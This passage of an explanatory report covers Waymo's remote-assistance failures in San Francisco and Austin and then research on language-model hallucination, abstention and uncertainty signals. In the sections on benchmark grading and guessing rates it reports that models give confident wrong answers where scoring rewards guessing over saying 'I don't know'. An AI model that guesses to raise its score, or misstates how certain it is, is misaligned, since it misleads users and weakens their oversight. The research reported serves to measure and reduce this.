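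The harm also depends on what a car does while it waits. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that a truck that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox said it tracks how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact, but in San Francisco many stopped in traffic lanes. Smith says a system that pauses in a lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than the one Waymo claims.

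### Giving the cars more context

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask remote staff for help less often. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told San Francisco's supervisors that with this information, cars at unlit traffic signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

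Part of this remedy looks sound. A single unlit signal may be broken, or the car's cameras may have missed the light. News of a power cut makes the first explanation far more likely. The news is a new input, like location in the house sales example. It also reaches every car at once, whereas hiring more agents would help only in proportion to their number.

But a car can't tell from a message about the power supply what is happening at a particular junction. In San Francisco, police officers had to direct traffic by hand at some of them. A car that no longer asks for help at dark signals needs to recognise an officer's gestures, a fire hose across the road or a driver who does not stop, when the streets look least like its training data. Asking less often raises coverage, but it may also raise selective risk.

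The risk added by dropping the questions depends on how often agents had been correcting the cars. Suppose cars would have sent 2,000 requests during a power cut. If agents reverse the car's plan once in 1,000 requests, dropping the questions leads to two bad crossings. If they reverse it once in 50, it leads to 40. Waymo presumably knows the real rate and may have good reasons for the change, but it keeps this figure, among others, confidential.

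The remedy also covers only one kind of emergency. An earthquake, which Koopman mentioned to Fortune, could damage roads and mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and cars might then receive neither the message nor an agent's reply. Waymo told the supervisors that it had also set up a system for ranking urgent problems and trained more hotline staff. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not tell the supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would have more capacity.

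### A school bus in Austin

Investigators have not reported a queue in the Austin incident. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

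Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The car had stopped and sent the agent a question about the fact that mattered, so the system had worked until the agent answered. The NTSB is still investigating and has not said why the agent answered incorrectly, so any explanation is speculative. The agent may have seen the strobing lights at a moment when they looked dark. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo has been testing with Austin's buses to study their lighting patterns. The agent may also have taken the passing traffic as evidence that the bus was not loading. The question's wording could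 have contributed too, because "No" may mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. Waymo scores its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which might encourage quick answers.

Waymo's main safeguard against bad advice is that the car can reject it. Senator Markey's report cites Austin as a reason to doubt this, and the criticism seems right. A car can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist there. But the safeguard is weakest when the car most needs the agent, because an answer is much harder to reject if the car asked the question for lack of conclusive evidence.

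A system could still weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose the car's software gives a 90% probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active fall from 9 to 1 to

$$9\times\frac{0.02}{0.98}\approx 0.18,$$

which is a probability of about 16%. That is low enough to make "not active" the better guess, but far too high to justify driving past a bus that may be loading children. If a needless wait costs 1 and illegally passing the bus costs 1,000, the car should move only when the probability is below about 0.1%. It would do better to stay put and ask a second agent. Waymo has not said what probability its software gave, or whether it combines answers in this way.

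The report also raises the possibilities that the agent lacked a US driving licence and that a slow connection delivered an outdated picture, but these fit the incident less well. The agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds, and the car was standing still in front of a bus that kept its stop arms out. The error in Austin is therefore poor evidence against overseas staffing, though such staffing may raise other concerns.

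### The recall and the investigations

Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour near school buses. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus, then driven around its front and down its left side near pupils who were getting off. In December, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles.

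NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the defect to an August 2025 software update, not to remote agents. The update changed how Waymo's software predicted other road users' movements. Waymo's cars are programmed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and after the update the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in its way, so the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this. It installed a correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

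Even after the correction, a car could still pass a stopped school bus if a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, as happened in Austin about eight weeks later. The count of violations after the recall is therefore hard to interpret, because it may include both software errors and human errors, which need different remedies.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further investigation covering 2,895 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The agency wants to know whether the recall fixed the problem and what caused the later incidents, most of which happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Austin's schools have documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

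In response, Waymo said it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This is some evidence of improvement, but schools were closed for part of that period. A citation also requires someone to notice the violation and act on it, and the first known case of the recalled defect did not lead to a citation.

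The NTSB's report on Austin was still preliminary in September 2026 and named no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January, so in 2027 or early 2028. The final report is the most likely source of an explanation for the agent's answer.

### Rules for the people who answer

California approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. They set training standards for remote staff and require those who only advise to hold a valid driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An earlier draft would also have required these advisers to hold a special permit, but the final rules require one only for staff who drive vehicles remotely. Companies must also answer calls from emergency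 crews within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*.

The 30-second rule addresses delays like the 53-minute call in San Francisco, but it does not limit how long a car may wait for an agent. A company could meet it by moving staff from answering cars to answering phone calls. Licences and training might reduce errors like the one in Austin, although Waymo already required both.

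San Francisco's requests to the state more directly address the cause of the December backlog. The city wants companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, rehearse them with city agencies, and disclose where and for how long their cars get stuck. A rehearsal could show how many cars a given number of agents can help at once. Companies cannot learn this from ordinary days, when requests arrive separately.

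Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. In March 2026 he asked NHTSA to investigate the practice and announced plans for a bill covering where remote staff may work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, had already asked the Department of Transportation to look into agents abroad. The reporting requirement could help most with the two failures if it covers how long cars wait for replies at the busiest times and how often the replies are wrong. A limit on connection delays would have changed little in either city, since the data may have crossed the network in a fraction of a second while a car in San Francisco waited minutes for a person to become free.

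## Language models asked about facts they have rarely seen

Waymo's cars can send a hard question to remote staff. A language model that answers the public usually has no staff to refer questions to, so the user has to act as the operator and decide whether to believe the reply. This is difficult because the model can write as fluently about a fact that never appeared in its training text as about one that appeared thousands of times. Even in a very large collection of text, most particular facts are rare. Einstein's birthday is on many pages, but an ordinary person's may be in one obituary or nowhere.

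### Facts that appear exactly once

A *base model* is a language model that has been trained to predict text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a lower bound on how often such a model makes plausible false statements, or "hallucinations". For example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

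The argument starts from a method Alan Turing devised for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, with 200,000 people mentioned once each and 40,000 better-known people mentioned 20 times each. One more statement from the same sources would have about a 20% chance of being about somebody new. A statement removed at random from the million can stand in for the new one. Its subject is missing from the remaining text only if that was the only statement about them, which is true of 200,000 of the million statements.

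Birthdays follow no pattern, so for unfamiliar people a model can only guess among 365 dates. A base model imitates its sources, so it will give dates for these people about as often as the sources do, and nearly all of the dates will be wrong. This puts its error rate just under 20%.

The facts seen once are used only to estimate how many facts the model has never seen, so the bound would still hold if the model perfectly memorised all 200,000 facts it saw once. The 20% is a share of statements rather than people, 83% of whom appear only once in this example.

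With $s$ for the share of statements that appear once, the theorem is

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of training statements, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It holds with at least 99% probability. For a million statements and $\delta=0$, the correction terms are large and the guaranteed error rate is only 7.7%. For 100 million statements with the same $s$, it is 18%. For 10,000, the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model errs at most 20.1% of the time in the 100-million case, so nobody could raise the bound much.

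The calibration condition requires only that the model produce statements above one particular probability threshold about as often as they occur in the training text. Ordinary training tends to ensure this, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has one right answer written in one way, and that users ask about people as often as the text mentions them. Real text contains mistakes, and users may ask more about obscure people, so actual error rates could well be higher.

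Rarity does not explain every false statement. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for a base model to err on facts that appear several times, such as references to books and articles. Yet invented references have been among the best-known errors of language models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the 2025 paper, suggests that neural networks may store such facts less reliably than a database would. A theoretical follow-up, *Innovation* (2026), adds that one form of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative for a large enough corpus without a further assumption about how probable the unseen facts are.

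The bound also doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished product. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never outputs a made-up birthday. It fails the calibration condition because its replies no longer resemble the training text. When a birthday is unknown, a good base model represents the uncertainty correctly by giving each date a probability of about 1 in 365. The user loses that information when the software picks one date and prints it.

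### Grading that rewards guessing

Training after the base stage could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

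The *Nature* version compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column below subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong ones.

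The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. With a target of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, so answering is worth +0.2 at 80% confidence and −0.2 at 70%. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of $1-t$.

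To test the effect of the scoring rule, the researchers added a simple safeguard to four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The safeguard cut wrong answers sharply but lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer seeking the highest accuracy score would leave it out. When the question stated the scoring rule, versions of the safeguard adapted to it improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero.

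This is good evidence that accuracy tables penalise a useful safeguard. It is weaker evidence that the tables cause the guessing, because nobody retrained a model under different rules. Stating the penalty was also not enough by itself. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The human ratings that developers use to train assistants may also contribute to the guessing. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined such ratings and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

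### Reading uncertainty from an answer

A language model gives a probability to each *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes little compute, but the result depends on the choice of wording as well as uncertainty about the facts. For example, a model that gives Paris a 90% probability of being the answer might split that equally between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so that each gets 30%. Training after the base stage can also distort the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4, which show that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

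Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. When Zhou and colleagues prompted models from 2023 to express their certainty in words, 47% of the answers that sounded certain were wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, had more success asking for numbers. In their puzzle task, a model had to work out which piece a person was describing. Its token probabilities averaged 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time. When they asked it to divide its confidence among the candidate pieces, its confidence came much closer to its accuracy, but a randomly chosen correct placement still received higher confidence than an incorrect one only 65% of the time.

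*Semantic entropy* measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. The software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

$$H=-\sum_k q_k\log_2 q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and to reply only if it knew, three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Three meanings with equal shares give 1.58 bits, a clear warning. (The right date is in autumn.) If the replies had been "3 July", "July 3rd" and "the third of July", the entropy would have been zero despite the different wording.

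But the entropy would also be zero if the model gave the same wrong date every time. This can happen when many web pages repeat an error, or when training has made one guess much more likely than the alternatives. A deep ensemble has the same limitation when its members share a mistake.

The experiment with paired answers indicates roughly how common repeated mistakes are. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores.

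| Model | Wrong answers without the check | Wrong answers that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

About a third of the mistakes went undetected in three of the models, and two-thirds in Claude Opus 4.5. A few may have been missed because the model misjudged whether its answers agreed. More samples would expose some of the rest. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, two samples will both contain it 64% of the time, but ten samples will all contain it only 11% of the time. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, extra samples won't expose the mistake.

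High semantic entropy can also mislead. A model asked to name a French river may give five different answers, all correct. None of these signals measures how often a fact appeared in training, so an operator can't use them to tell a rare fact from an ambiguous question.

### From AbstentionBench to the guessing rates of 2026

In 2025, models were poor at recognising questions they could not answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise and others lacked essential details. One asked how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

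Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, which the training had targeted. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing information, the models almost never abstained when they should have. Some included doubts in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models had internal signals that a problem had no solution but did not abstain. In those cases the model had a usable signal but no mechanism that made it abstain.

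AbstentionBench mostly tests whether a model can detect a flaw in the question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models on sound questions about obscure facts, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing firm behind it, reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

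Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it does not answer correctly. The rates of leading models differed widely in autumn 2026. The firm lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, while its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

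This does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong, because the measure leaves out every question that a model gets right. Three invented models, each asked 1,000 questions, show the difference:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable, often guesses | 700 | 177 | 123 | 59% | 20% |
| Less knowledgeable, often guesses | 300 | 413 | 287 | 59% | 58% |
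| Less knowledgeable, rarely guesses | 300 | 28 | 672 | 4% | 9% |

The last column shows the selective risk, which matters most to somebody reading an answer. A model that knows little can also have a low guessing rate. The tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the current version, with 79% of the questions answered correctly.

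Companies also use "hallucination rate" for other measures. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours. A different denominator could explain much of the gap between such figures and 59%. If a model answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, about 3% of all its replies are wrong.

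The most cautious models now clearly guess less often. When GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, the lowest guessing rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 17%. But a powerful model may still guess often, and the amount of reasoning may still matter. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% at medium effort, while the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 11% at high effort. This single comparison fits the pattern in AbstentionBench. Web search can supply facts that a model never learned, but the model must still either answer or abstain when the search finds nothing.

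### Choosing how often a model answers

A hospital might want a model to answer only when it is almost certain, while a student looking for ideas might accept many mistakes. Developers can train a model to abstain by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones more than "I don't know", but the model's abstention rate is then fixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, retrained one such model with different rewards for abstaining, and the share of questions it answered barely changed.

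Their alternative, TAPS, separates answering from deciding when to withhold an answer. They first train the model only to answer correctly. A small program called a probe then uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether each answer is right. The system withholds answers that score below a threshold, which the user can change without retraining.

To find out why training for abstention had looked better than a threshold, Zhang and colleagues separated its effect on the answers from its effect on which answers were withheld. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and the system withholds 300 answers. With plain token probabilities, about 59% of the withheld answers in their tests were wrong. That would leave 223 mistakes among the remaining 700 answers, an error rate of 32%. With semantic entropy, about 85% of the withheld answers were wrong, which would cut the error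 rate to 21%. Training for abstention was no better than semantic entropy for selecting which answers to withhold, but it did improve the answers. A net gain of 35 right answers, close to the average they measured, would lower the error rate from 21% to 16%.

At equal coverage, TAPS had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL, the strongest of three methods that train models to abstain. TAPS did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons, so its main advantage is the adjustable threshold. It trains its model with a reward that treats "I don't know" as a mistake, the kind of incentive that Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing. The result qualifies their argument about grading, because this incentive does little harm if something outside the model checks each answer before a user sees it.

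The probe learns from questions with known answers, so it may be unreliable on topics those questions do not cover. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell a model through an online service generally do not provide. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so the researchers had to refit the probe afterwards.

### Agents that should stop and ask

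In the sepsis system COMPOSER-LLM, a language model gives uncertain cases a second assessment. When a language model does the main task, someone else has to handle the cases it is uncertain about. This matters most for *agents*, models that can use software to edit records, send messages or make payments, because a payment may be impossible to reverse, whereas a reader can ignore a wrong sentence.

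Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that tests of agents reward carrying on, much as tests of knowledge reward guessing. They cite a finding that, in tests of agents that browse the web, abstaining earns no points, which is also the score for exposing somebody's credit card details. They propose that software should block an agent's next action under any of three conditions:

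- Required information is missing. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah and how much.
- The agent can't confirm the current state, such as whether its last change was saved. It should make one limited check and hand the task to a person if that fails.
- The action is a serious commitment that nobody has approved. The agent should explain the consequences and ask for permission.

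Each tool's requirements trigger these pauses, regardless of how confident the model is. In 144 test scenarios with seven model families, the software blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability on authorised tasks. Like Waymo's confirmation protocols, such rules cover only problems that engineers foresaw. A tool that requires a dog's weight would force an agent to ask for it before ordering medicine. But if the agent has the weight and enters the wrong dose of a rarely used drug from memory, every field is complete and the order goes through.

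For errors of that kind, the system needs a signal of uncertainty about the result itself. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on clinical audits, which check past care against medical standards. In one task, an agent searched a patient's records to determine whether an intensive care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returned "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for medically ambiguous cases. It also stated its confidence, and a policy determined whether to accept the result or send it to a clinician.

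Across 750 cases and 16 systems, systems with similar accuracy could need different amounts of human review. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a reliability target of 76%, the system with GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, while the one with Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

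Those shares look surprisingly high. If reviewers corrected every mistake, checking a random 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases would raise its accuracy to about 83%. The target presumably allows for statistical uncertainty, imperfect reviewers or requirements beyond a correct verdict. Meeting such a low target is also weak evidence of safety, since a system could do so and still be wrong in nearly a quarter of cases. The audits covered past patients, so they don't show how clinicians would handle cases an agent sent them during a working day.

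Agents also ask for clarification too rarely when they are not required to. In the puzzle task, GPT-4.1 asked on only 3.5% of turns, and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Part of the problem was that the models did not act on their uncertainty, since the uncertainty they stated did rise as instructions became vaguer. But their stated uncertainty hardly changed when the set contained similar-looking pieces, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%.

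### Hedges and highlighted words

People respond to warnings in text, but often in ways that designers did not intend. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. The participants had degrees but no medical jobs, and they could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw *token-level* marks, with a darker red background on words to which the model had given a lower probability. The fourth saw *relation-level* marks, a diagram of the claims for and against the answer with an uncertainty score on each.

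| Display | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Relation-level marks | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| Token-level marks | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change |

Token-level marks made people agree with the AI more often, by about six percentage points both when it was right and when it was wrong. People may have assumed that unmarked words had been checked, but the experiment didn't test this. People shown a diagram with relation-level marks checked outside sources less. Neither display reliably improved accuracy.

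Less checking is a particular problem for rare facts, because the diagram's scores come from the same model that lacks the knowledge. The study can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the token marks used word probabilities, the diagram used the model's stated confidence, and the two looked completely different. Villavicencio and colleagues accepted these differences because real products would differ in the same ways.

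Hedged wording has a stronger effect. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's". People chose to rely on confident replies about 90% of the time, and to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the reply was hedged. They also relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is", about 90% of the time, so people trusted replies that didn't mention confidence nearly as much as those that claimed certainty. When the researchers asked models from 2023 ordinary questions without requesting a confidence level, only 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt.

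Whether hedges help depends on which answers they are attached to. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle task. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong placements. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, and a hedge whenever the placement was wrong, people accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. But the researchers knew which placements were wrong, just as Jabbour and colleagues did when they withheld predictions from clinicians. When hedges were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, people deferred to them without making better decisions, and the hedges could do more harm than good.

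An AI's misplaced confidence can also have lasting effects. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had people answer 50 questions with feedback after each. For one group, the AI sounded certain about five wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Its wording was reliable for the remaining 30, but this group's scores stayed lower on those too.
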